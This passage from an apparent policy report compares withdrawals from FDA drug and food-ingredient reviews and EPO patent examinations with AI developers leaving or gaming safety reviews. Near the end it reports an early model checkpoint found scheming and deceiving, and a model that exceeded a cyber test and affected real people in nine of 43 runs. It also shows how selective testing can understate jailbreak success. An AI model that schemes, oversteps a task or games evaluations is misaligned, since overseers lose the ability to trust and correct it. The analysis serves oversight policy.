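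The policy therefore covers a withdrawn application only if the FDA had already sent a complete response letter. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw before the letter is sent, and the publication of these letters gives it a new reason to do so. The policy doesn't cover refuse-to-file letters or the FDA's letters acknowledging withdrawals. European regulators publish assessments of withdrawn medicines, but Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* that the FDA has no equivalent. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026), from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), recommends that the FDA provide information and explanations for withdrawn applications. Peter Lurie, the president of CSPI, a consumer group, led the 2015 study.

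Some of the published letters revealed applications that outsiders had not known about. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler (2026) report in *CRL Release Update* that the firm found 127 letters about unapproved applications in the database, and that at least 36 of them (28%) concerned applications that had never been public. The firm had an interest in finding such cases, because each one appears to break the confidentiality rule. Still, the count suggests that companies can keep a substantial share of failed applications secret, even in an industry that investors watch closely.

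The petition's other arguments would be familiar to an AI developer. One is that competitors can learn from mistakes that set the applicant back by months. Another is that investors may abandon a drug the company could still fix, because the letter presents only the FDA's side. The petition asked the agency at least to warn companies before each release and let them propose redactions.

The FDA stopped publishing its drug rejection letters that April. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026) reports that the agency posted 14 more in July, days after confirming the pause. Before leaving office, Commissioner Marty Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters. The legal basis for publishing them is currently unclear, according to CSPI (2026). In October, the agency renewed its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes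 Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later, it seemed to have paused publication again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

Europe's duty to publish is set by law and has lasted since 2006. The American policy depended heavily on one commissioner, and the FDA suspended it at least once, and apparently twice, within 14 months. Officials paused CAISI's public reports on AI models just as easily.

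Publishing the letters may already have made companies more candid. According to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts think companies have disclosed more about refusals since July 2025. Nobody has yet tested that impression by repeating the 2015 comparison for the new letters, but it is plausible because a company gains little by omitting an objection that the FDA is about to publish.

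### Food ingredients and the right to stop a review

American law requires FDA approval for substances that companies add to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise them as safe for their intended use. Congress created this exemption, usually called GRAS, in 1958. It covers familiar ingredients such as vinegar, but a company can also apply it to a new substance on its own judgment, without telling the FDA or the public.

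A company that wants an outside check can send the FDA a voluntary notice describing the ingredient, its uses and the evidence that it is safe. The FDA began accepting these notices in the late 1990s and made the procedure permanent in 2016. It first decides whether a notice is complete enough to file. It then has 180 days to respond and can extend that by 90 days. During that time, its scientists often ask the company questions.

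If the evidence satisfies the FDA, it writes that it has no questions about the company's conclusion. This letter can reassure customers, but it isn't an approval. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA can write that the notice doesn't give a sufficient basis for considering the ingredient safe. But a company that has heard the agency's doubts can avoid that letter by asking the FDA to "cease to evaluate" the notice. The FDA then confirms in writing that it has stopped. The company can send a new notice later, and in the meantime it can sell the ingredient if it still considers the ingredient safe.

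The FDA posts its reply in a public inventory of the notices it has filed, including those still under review, so anyone can see that a review began and that the company ended it. But the reply usually gives little idea of what troubled the FDA. Those details are in the agency's memos and correspondence, which people have to request under the Freedom of Information Act. A company can also stay out of the inventory by consulting the FDA informally and never sending a notice if the news is bad.

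In its 2014 report *Generally Recognized as Secret*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, calculated that about one in five notices ended in an FDA rejection or a withdrawal prompted by the agency. Formal rejections are rare, so in most of these cases the company asked the FDA to stop its evaluation. The proportion is roughly twice the recent withdrawal rate for European drug applications, as one would expect if companies withdraw more readily when they can sell the product anyway. But food notices and drug applications differ in many other ways.

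### Ingredients on sale after a withdrawn notice

NRDC obtained FDA correspondence about several withdrawn notices and highlighted four substances. The agency had questioned whether EGCG, a compound from green tea, might cause leukaemia in unborn children, and whether sweet lupin might cause reactions in people with peanut allergies. It had noted that people might consume theobromine, a stimulant in chocolate, at more than five times the level the company's own consultant had reported as safe, and it had a similar worry about GABA, a substance that carries signals in the brain. NRDC found all four listed as ingredients in foods on sale. Food labels don't identify suppliers, so this doesn't prove that the companies that withdrew the notices supplied the ingredients, but the withdrawals hadn't kept the substances off the market.

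At least one company has sold an ingredient after withdrawing it from FDA review. Impossible Foods makes a plant-based burger with soy leghemoglobin, an iron-containing protein that gives the burger a meaty taste and colour. The company's own expert panel had judged the protein safe, and in 2014 the company sent the FDA a notice. In August 2015, FDA officials told the company that its arguments weren't enough to establish safety. That November, the company asked the agency to stop evaluating the notice, and the burger went on sale in restaurants in July 2016.

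The FDA's doubts became widely known only in August 2017, when the New York Times reported on documents that campaign groups had obtained through a freedom of information request. Impossible Foods replied that the burger was safe and legal, and that the company had withdrawn the notice to collect more evidence. It sent a new notice that autumn, with a feeding study in rats, and the FDA answered in July 2018 that it had no questions.

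Diners had therefore eaten the burger for a year without knowing that the regulator had found the evidence inadequate. But the protein passed after the company did more work, so it would have been wrong to take the withdrawal as proof of danger. The inventory entry alone had attracted little attention. A public register of AI reviews might have the same problem, and journalists and customers would probably need at least a short statement of the reviewer's concern to know which withdrawals to ask about.

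The food industry responds to criticism of the GRAS system by saying that companies must meet the same safety standard whether or not they notify the FDA, and that the agency can act against an unsafe ingredient at any time. In 2014 the Grocery Manufacturers Association, then the main trade group for food companies, also promised a common method for judging safety and a database of the industry's judgments that the FDA could consult. The industry is right about the legal standard, but the FDA can't easily act against an ingredient it doesn't know about. NRDC had identified 275 substances from 56 companies that seemed to be on sale without a notice to the agency.

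### GRAS reform in 2026

In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' right to decide privately that an ingredient is safe. In August 2026 the FDA proposed a milder rule. NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) explains that companies would still judge safety themselves but would have to notify the agency. They could keep selling the ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026).

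The proposal also covers many ingredients already on the market. For these, companies could use a shorter temporary procedure that doesn't initially require safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026). There are seven exceptions, including one for uses covered by an existing "no questions" letter.

None of this is in force yet. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026) calculates that companies would have to comply 18 months after a final rule took effect. Some critics doubt that the FDA has the legal authority to demand notices, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) raises the question of whether the agency has the capacity to run the programme.

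Compulsory notices might not stop companies from withdrawing. According to Haynes Boone's *Your Review and Input Is Needed*, a company would meet its obligation once the FDA filed the notice. If the final rule lets companies halt an evaluation after that, a company could hear the FDA's doubts, end the review and keep selling the ingredient. The main benefit would be that the FDA, and probably the public, knew about the ingredient. A similar rule for AI would require every developer to register a model for review but let it stop the review and launch.

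### How far AI review resembles the food system

Today's AI reviews are more like the FDA's GRAS ("generally recognized as safe") process for food ingredients than its drug approval process. In both AI review and GRAS, the company decides whether to ask for an outside check, and it can leave the review and still sell the product. AI review resembles drug approval mainly in its secrecy, and may now be the more secretive of the two, because a drug company at least has to consider that the FDA may publish a refusal.

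The public is better informed about food reviews because of the inventory. Neither CAISI nor AISI keeps a similar public list.

If the FDA concludes that experts don't generally recognise a withdrawn food ingredient as safe, it can still treat the ingredient as an unapproved additive, which is illegal to sell. American law has no equivalent general safety test for AI models, so a finding that Heron can break into computers wouldn't by itself make the model illegal to sell.

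Secrecy is less justified for food than for AI models. An ingredient can't be generally recognised as safe unless the main evidence is available to experts, so companies rely largely on published research. A criminal could also use a detailed account of how testers got past Heron's safeguards, but not an FDA memo about theobromine.

An ingredient is also easier to follow from one review to the next than an AI model is. Impossible Foods submitted the same protein again with more evidence, so anyone could connect the second notice to the first. Heron's developer would probably return with a retrained checkpoint, perhaps under a new name, so a public list of AI reviews would have to record which earlier version the checkpoint came from.

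## What do patent applicants do after an unfavourable search report?

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years. A company that fails to get one can usually still sell the invention. In this respect, patent applicants are like food companies that withdraw a notice from the FDA. The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents for most of Europe, opens most of its files to the public, and economists have used them to estimate how many applicants drop their applications because of what the examiners found.

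Most applicants who get an unfavourable report continue with the application but narrow their claims. Among those who do not get a patent, far more withdraw than wait for a refusal, but it is hard to tell how many withdrew because of the examination.

### From filing to decision

A patent application contains numbered claims that state what the applicant wants the exclusive right to. An examiner at the European Patent Office (EPO) searches older patents and publications for evidence that the invention isn't new, or that a specialist would have found it obvious. The search report lists the documents found and marks the damaging ones "X" if they undermine a claim by themselves, or "Y" if they do so in combination with another document.

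Since July 2005 the search report has come with a written opinion, an early finding on whether the application seems to meet the legal requirements. According to *Extended European Search Reports*, a guide from the patent attorney firm Mewburn Ellis, the opinion should help applicants decide whether to continue and pay for examination.

The EPO publishes the application about 18 months after the applicant first applied for a patent on the invention in any country. Once the search report is public, the applicant has six months to request examination. During examination, the examiners send further objections and the applicant replies with arguments or amended claims. The EPO then grants or refuses the patent, unless the applicant withdraws first, either explicitly or by missing a deadline.

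An unfavourable first report is normal, and applicants usually respond by amending their claims. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit (2026), in *Why Patent Applications Fail*, followed 1,530 inventions submitted to the European Patent Office (EPO) and its Japanese and American counterparts. In their first reports, EPO examiners objected to about 90% of the independent claims, which set out an invention's essential features. Applicants amended their claims in 92% of their replies, and the share of independent claims facing objections fell to 69% in the examiners' last reports. The EPO still granted 62% of the applications.

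Amending patent claims after an unfavourable search report resembles dropping a capability claim from an AI review, except that the amendments stay in the public file, so anyone can see what the applicant gave up.

### Leaving before the file opens

An applicant who withdraws early enough can keep the application secret. Rule 67 of the European Patent Convention, the treaty that governs the EPO, forbids publication if the applicant withdraws before the office has finished its technical preparations (EPO's *Publication of the European patent application*). The preparations count as finished five weeks before the 18 months run out (EPO's *Publication of application*). The cut-off was seven weeks until the EPO's *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 25 April 2006* (2006) shortened it because publishing technology had improved.

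Suppose a company first files for an invention on 1 January 2026. The 18 months end on 1 July 2027, so its last day for a secret withdrawal is 27 May 2027. The company has almost 17 months to receive the search report and decide if it filed with the EPO from the start, but less than five if it filed with a national office and applied to the EPO a year later. The EPO sometimes publishes the search report after the application, so a company may have to choose between secrecy and a patent before it knows what the search found.

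Some applicants withdraw mainly for secrecy. A company with an international application, which keeps open the option of seeking patents in many countries, can withdraw it on the condition that doing so prevents publication. If the request comes too late for that, the application continues, according to xepc.eu's *Conditional withdrawal*.

Applicants can have legitimate reasons to withdraw an application before it is published. A company that expects to fail can keep the invention as a trade secret. It can also improve the application and file again, without its own earlier text counting against the invention's novelty.

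After the cut-off, the applicant can no longer count on secrecy. The EPO doesn't publish the written opinion with the search report, but anyone can read it in the file once the application is public, according to the EPO's *The European patent grant procedure*. The file stays open to the public even if the applicant later withdraws the application.

Europe's system therefore includes both situations an AI developer might face. An applicant who reads a bad opinion before the cut-off can withdraw without the public finding out, as Heron's developer could. After the cut-off, any withdrawal is public. Research based on published files covers only the public withdrawals, so it cannot be used to estimate how many applicants withdraw secretly.

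Until a reform in 2000, the US patent office disclosed only the applications it granted, so outsiders couldn't tell refused applications from withdrawn ones. Schettino and Sterlacchini (2008), in *Determinants of Patent Withdrawals*, give this as the main reason researchers studied withdrawals mostly in Europe.

### Why refusals are a poor measure of strictness

The EPO formally refuses few applications. *The rigour of EPO's patentability criteria* (Lazaridis and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, 2007) reports that the office traditionally granted at least 60% and refused 5%, while applicants withdrew 30–35%. The refusal rate alone makes the office look more lenient than it is, because an examiner's letter can also discourage an applicant into withdrawing, which has the same effect as a refusal. The paper calls this an "induced withdrawal".

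Schettino and Sterlacchini describe how the 2007 study counted induced withdrawals. The study covered applications filed from 1985 to 2004, excluding those still awaiting a decision. It separated applicants who withdrew after the search report from those who withdrew during examination, and counted all withdrawals during examination as induced. These made up 17% of all applications.

On this basis, Lazaridis and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie estimated that examiners had induced up to 54% of withdrawals. Induced withdrawals and refusals together made up as much as 23% of applications, more than four times the refusal rate. Counting only negative AI reports could similarly understate how many reviews were going badly. If developers behaved like these patent applicants, and an institute published one negative report for every twenty reviews, another three or four of the twenty might have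 ended in withdrawal after bad early findings.

Danish applicants also withdrew about eight applications for every one the EPO refused. Schneider (2007), in *The Outcome of Patent Applications*, examined 5,347 of their applications from 1978 to 1997. Applicants withdrew 430 after the search report and another 1,147 during examination, while the EPO refused 191.

Experienced applicants were especially good at avoiding refusals. Schneider's figures show nine withdrawals for every refusal among applicants with no previous record, and sixteen among those with more than 100 earlier applications. These large firms were more likely than others to request examination and then more likely to withdraw during it, but those that stayed to the end had a better chance of getting a patent. Schneider calls this "trial and error", in which firms apply for many patents, learn what the examiners think, and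 wait for a decision only when the prospects are good. The few companies that build the most advanced AI models also go through repeated reviews, so they could learn to time their withdrawals in the same way.

### From timing to motive

The 2007 estimate infers why applicants withdrew from when they withdrew, so it can overstate the number of induced withdrawals. Some withdrawals during examination are very unlikely to be a response to the examiner's objections. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit cite an estimate that 10% of EPO applicants drop out after the office tells them it intends to grant the patent, just before they would have to pay for translations and renewals.

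The method can also give too low a number, because it leaves out applicants who withdrew between the search report and examination. Schneider found that X documents made applicants more likely to withdraw at that point as well as later. Y documents had a clear effect only during examination, perhaps because applicants didn't see the problem until an examiner explained how the documents fitted together. The differences were modest. Withdrawn applications had about one X document on average, compared with 0.77 for those that reached a decision, so many applicants with damaging reports must have continued.

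The applications in the 2007 study date from before the EPO began sending written opinions, and early exits may have become more common since then. In 2008 applicants abandoned 22% of cases after a first opinion, and another 28% ended in a later withdrawal or a refusal, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *European Patent Office Patent Applications Slow As Rejections Rise* (2009). Counting only late withdrawals would miss any of the 22% that were abandoned because of the opinion.

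A bad report may have led to a withdrawal even when the two are far apart in time. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit cite research showing that applicants speed up their most valuable applications but slow the process when a withdrawal or refusal is near. A pending application still has some value, because competitors don't know whether it will become a patent.

To get closer to applicants' motives, van Pottelsberghe and Petit looked at what the examiners had written. Ten master's students spent several months reading the three offices' reports on the 1,530 inventions and counting the objections to independent claims. A report was rated positive if it contained no objections or if the office had announced that it intended to grant the patent. It was rated negative if it contained more objections than successful applicants usually face, and moderate if it fell in between. When the EPO had issued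 several reports, the last was rated moderate if it contained one objection and negative if it contained two.

They then sorted the failures. If an applicant withdrew after a positive report, they assumed an economic reason, such as a shrinking market or a lack of money. They treated a withdrawal after a negative report as effectively a refusal. After a moderate report, the classification depended on whether the applicant had replied. If the applicant replied and then withdrew before hearing back, they classed the reason as economic, because the applicant had learned nothing new about its chances. If the applicant withdrew without replying, they counted the withdrawal as induced, unless the applicant had already been ignoring the office's reports.

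Under these rules, 47% of the 587 failures at the EPO were economic. Stricter and looser versions of the rules gave 37% and 55%. Examiners were therefore responsible for roughly half of the failures. Those failures made up 20% of all EPO applications in the sample, close to the 2007 study's upper estimate of 23%, although the samples and methods differ and the agreement may be partly luck.

The comparison between offices somewhat supports the sorting. When the other two offices had granted a patent for the same invention, 41% of failures were economic, compared with 29% when the invention had failed everywhere. One would expect this difference if the method works, because an invention that two offices have accepted is less likely to have a fatal flaw. The pattern was strongest for failures in Japan and wasn't clear for those in the United States.

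The method still has weaknesses. An examiner's objections may force a company to narrow its claims until the patent is hardly worth having. If the company then withdraws after a clean final report, this counts as economic under the rules, even though the objections destroyed the patent's value. The rules also treat some applications that ended without any report as having had a positive one. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit think they have probably underestimated the economic share overall, partly because their sample contains many well-funded companies with valuable inventions.

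They estimate that examiners stopped 20% of applications at the EPO, slightly less than the 25% in Japan and 23% in the United States. The EPO's reputation for rigour comes from its average grant rate of 55%, compared with just over 70% in the other two. Its grant rate makes it look strict and its refusal rate makes it look lenient because neither accounts for why the other applicants dropped out.

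### What applicants give as their reasons

The EPO has also asked applicants why they withdraw applications. In its *Applicant Panel Survey 2007* (2008), a third of respondents had withdrawn applications in 2006, and they estimated how many of those withdrawals each of several reasons had influenced. Of those who answered about the invention's declining economic importance, 46% said it had influenced more than half of their withdrawals. Only 19% said the same of a discouraging search report.

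Examiners may have had more influence than this suggests, because the questionnaire split their influence into several reasons. Besides the search report, it asked about negative letters during examination, newly found documents, and demands to narrow the invention. Between 11% and 16% of respondents gave each of these three as a reason for more than half of their withdrawals. Respondents could give several reasons for the same withdrawal, so the percentages can't be added up to find the examiners' total share. Some companies also had trouble working out their reasons, which suggests many of the answers were rough guesses.

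Applicants' resources matter too. Schettino and Sterlacchini studied applications from the Marche region of Italy. Applicants who used only local patent attorneys withdrew 28% of their applications before examination, compared with 9% for those who also, or only, used attorneys from elsewhere. Damaging documents also made these early withdrawals more likely. For later withdrawals, the only clear factor was that applicants seeking protection in more countries were less likely to withdraw. Schettino and Sterlacchini suspect that the examiners' letters, which they hadn't studied, explain much of the rest. That is plausible but weak evidence, because their study would also have missed a change in a company's plans or finances.

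Judging by these studies, examiners probably cause a large share of withdrawals, perhaps around half, but the date of a single withdrawal is not a reliable sign of its cause. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit recommend that applicants explain why they withdraw and that patent offices state more clearly how serious their objections are. For AI reviews, the date alone would be even less informative, because there are too few reviews to show what a typical withdrawal looks like.

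### Refunds for leaving early

The EPO gives applicants a financial reason to withdraw early. It refunds the whole examination fee if the application ends before examination begins, according to its *Preparing and filing a European patent application*. After that, an applicant can still get half back by withdrawing before the deadline for answering the examiners' first letter. An applicant who simply lets the deadline pass loses the refund. Early withdrawal saves the office the work of examining an application the applicant no longer wants, and gives it a clear end date without months of waiting for a reply.

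An applicant who isn't sure whether examination has begun can make the withdrawal conditional on a full refund, according to the EPO's *Request for examination and transmission of the dossier to the examining division*. Without that option, an applicant might keep an unwanted application going for fear of losing the refund.

The refunds are small, however. Schneider lists an examination fee of €1,430 in 2005. An average European patent cost about €8,070 to obtain for three countries and €20,175 for thirteen. An applicant with poor prospects would therefore save much more by avoiding later costs than from the refund. None of these studies measures how many withdrawals the refund causes.

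Reviewers of AI models would have little reason to offer a similar refund. When a patent applicant with a weak case withdraws, the examiners save time and the public loses almost nothing, since nobody gets a monopoly. If Heron's developer withdraws, the reviewers also save time, but the public loses the evidence from the review. Government institutes may also have no fee to refund.

The requirement to withdraw actively would be more useful. A reviewer could take a deposit and return it when the developer either finished the review or sent a dated notice of withdrawal. A developer that stopped answering would lose it. This wouldn't pay anyone to leave early, but it would prevent the kind of long dormancy that follows many of the FDA's refuse-to-file letters. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a large AI company, and smaller developers might then avoid the review altogether.

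### Where the comparison with AI fails

Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new and inventive, not whether it is safe, so a harmless device can fail because someone described it decades ago. The share of induced withdrawals is therefore evidence of how applicants react to an unfavourable search report, but it can't be used to estimate how many withdrawn AI models are hazardous.

When a patent application fails after publication, others can read how the invention works and may be free to use it, unless another patent covers it. The public may then be better off than if the patent had been granted, whereas an abandoned AI review can leave users exposed to a hidden danger.

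The case for secrecy is stronger for patents than for AI safety reviews. Inventors disclose their work in return for a monopoly, so it is reasonable to let them withdraw an application before publication if they no longer expect to get one. A patent application also mostly describes the invention, whereas a notice that a developer withdrew a model from review needn't contain any technical details.

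Outsiders, such as competitors, can also repeat a patent examiner's search because it relies on public documents. But nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the company's permission, and if the company releases a different checkpoint, the version that failed may never be available to anyone else.

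## Have AI developers held back models or results after unfavourable tests?

AI developers have kept test scores private, released models before their safety documents, and left a government institute out of pre-release testing. None of the best-documented cases shows a developer entering a safety institute's review, hearing a bad early finding and leaving because of it. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a model's withdrawal from review may never become public. Researchers can count withdrawn drug and patent applications because the authorities publish them.

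Suppose four of CAISI's first 40 evaluations ended in strategic withdrawal, about the rate at which companies withdraw European drug applications. If each withdrawal had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that outsiders had heard of none of them. With a 30% chance of exposure, it would still be 24%. The absence of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

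### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence that developers choose among private results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Users type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few developers test many unreleased versions at once and then choose which one to enter on the public leaderboard.

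"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed two million battles from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The data covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper identified unreleased models using about 5,800 battles collected from the site in early 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. It attributes 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43.

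Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of these private variants, so they don't know how many did badly or how much Meta gained by choosing among them. To measure the possible gain, they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the AI company where several of them work. They submitted two copies of a small model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other developers' models could fit between them on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

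The 17-point gap between the identical copies can only be due to chance, and it is unsurprising because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance and probably reflects some real difference in how much voters liked them.

The paper's computer simulations are less convincing. It gives the gain from testing ten variants as about 100 points in one passage, and the gain from testing 20 as about 50 in another. Testing more variants can't lower the best score a developer should expect, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. Cohere also competes on the leaderboard, so it has an interest in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges.

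LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the findings, saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases and that the simulations treated real differences between models as luck. If one of 27 variants really is better, choosing it is ordinary product development, but real differences between models don't explain the gap in scores between the identical copies. New votes after the release should gradually correct a lucky score, provided that voters are still judging the version that earned it.

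Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered LMArena's leaderboard in second place in April 2025, using an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the version Meta had released. The released, downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and said it would update its own policies to prevent similar confusion.

Models also disappear from the leaderboard for reasons unrelated to their developers' choices. Singh and colleagues found that the site had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Anyone who found a gap in a public register of AI reviews would also have to ask whether the developer or the reviewer had caused it.

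### How luck adds up over many tests

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score differs from their true level by an independent random error that follows a bell curve. On average, the best score will be 2.0 standard deviations too high, where the standard deviation is the typical size of the error. The best score also has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high, because each score has a 97.4% chance of being less than that, and the chance that all 27 are is 0.974²⁷, or about 50%.

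The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other numbers of variants. The Chatbot Arena figures are based on a standard deviation of 11 points, the value implied by the margins in the Cohere experiment if they are the usual 95% intervals. The last column shows an invented safety test in which testers make 200 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, with a true success rate of 15%. The developer reports only the variant with the lowest measured rate.

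| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score, in standard deviations | Gain on Chatbot Arena | Reported success rate of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 15% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 14% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 points | 12% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 11% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 10% |
| 43 | 2.2 | 24 points | 10% |

A gain of 22 points is small, since voters would prefer the model to an equally good rival about 53% of the time instead of 50%, but it could move the model several places up a crowded leaderboard. A developer with five private attempts gets more than half the gain it would get from 43.

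Real variants would gain less from luck if testers used the same 200 attacks on all of them, because the errors would overlap. However, a developer that tests repeatedly can also learn which responses score well. Singh and colleagues found that Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it entered three variants instead of one. In a separate experiment, they found that increasing the site's data from none to 70% of a model's training mix raised the model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A developer that went through several safety reviews could similarly train its model to resist the attacks the reviewer uses most.

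Developers are unlikely to send 27 checkpoints to a safety institute, because a thorough review takes weeks of experts' time. A developer can more easily test many checkpoints and pick the best result if it uses its own automated tests or a private evaluator whose contract forbids publication. Outsiders don't know how many attempts are made this way, so they have no figure to compare with Meta's 27 on Chatbot Arena. The public can use Chatbot Arena's anonymous models, but only the developer and its chosen testers can query a model in a private safety test.

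### Matching a test to the model on sale

Even if a developer publishes a good safety result, outsiders can't easily check that it applies to the model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell direct access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All nine gave their models version numbers or dates, and seven published safety measurements. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety documents.

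Developers can also change a model without changing its product name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Only two of the nine companies published a full list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or competitive use, which could discourage outsiders from running their own comparisons.

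One researcher scored the companies and the other checked the evidence. They used only what an outsider could see, so they don't claim that any company secretly swapped a failed model for another. But their findings imply that if Heron's developer withdrew one checkpoint and launched another, customers couldn't tell whether, or how much, the two differed.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

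Anthropic's decision not to give Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI is the best-known recent case of a missing review. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) wrote that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

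A possible explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with "every new frontier model".

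Anthropic's own announcement is consistent with this. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

According to Stan, Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. It isn't publicly established that the request reached Anthropic before the company decided what to do with Mythos 5.1. Kelly later wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model that month, in an article about the White House request and the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but the other accounts don't say that Anthropic declined.

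The White House request could by itself explain why Anthropic withheld the successor to Mythos 5, but the timing also fits a more suspicious explanation, that Anthropic wanted to avoid another embarrassing report. About a month earlier, in August, AISI had published an account of Mythos 5 acting against real people and organisations during a test. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, so it might not have been able to carry out its usual review in early September anyway. In October Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident alongside a new AISI report, which a company trying to avoid the institute would be unlikely to do.

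AISI's lack of access affected the general public as well as the few organisations that could use Mythos 5.1. TechSpot reports that Anthropic built the publicly released Fable 5.1 on the same underlying model. AISI could test Fable 5.1 after its release as any customer could, but Fable's stronger safeguards would hide some of what the underlying model can do. The American government may have tested the model first, but CAISI now publishes so little that the public couldn't expect an American report in place of the British one.

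The obstacle may have been temporary. The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies didn't immediately comment. If the Telegraph is right, an American developer that leaves AISI out of a future review can no longer cite that request as its reason, and outsiders should be more suspicious of a missing report.

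### A late model card from Google

In an older example of delay, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google described this release as experimental. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments on AI safety.

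This sequence of events does not show that a bad result caused the delay. Google was competing with other developers to release its models quickly, and a rushed launch would explain the late document equally well.

### Developers that published bad findings

Developers have also published findings that they could have tried to hide. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, included Apollo Research's assessment of an early checkpoint. Apollo advised against deploying the checkpoint, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said that further training had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Publishing Apollo's advice allowed readers to question how thorough the fix had been.

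In 2026 Anthropic documented Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had judged existing safeguards insufficient and had given only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards to stop people using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Anthropic told the public why it had held back the earlier model, which may have been easier because a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises its capability, unlike a report that its safeguards don't work.

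The findings about Mythos 5 were much less favourable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

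AISI published its account on 4 August, after Anthropic had launched the model, and both organisations published more in October. The case shows that AISI will publish serious findings about a named American model. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a finding known only to itself and the reviewer, because this incident had already affected people outside the test and would have been hard to keep secret.

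These cases can't show how often developers disclose bad findings, because any findings that developers successfully hid are missing from the comparison.

### How government action changes the incentive

A bad finding can now threaten a developer's sales as well as its reputation. The US government ordered Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, then allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

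If officials base such orders on a review's findings, finishing the review becomes riskier. If a bad report led to a shutdown that made Heron's launch worth nothing, the threshold for withdrawing in secret would rise from 62.5% to 70%.

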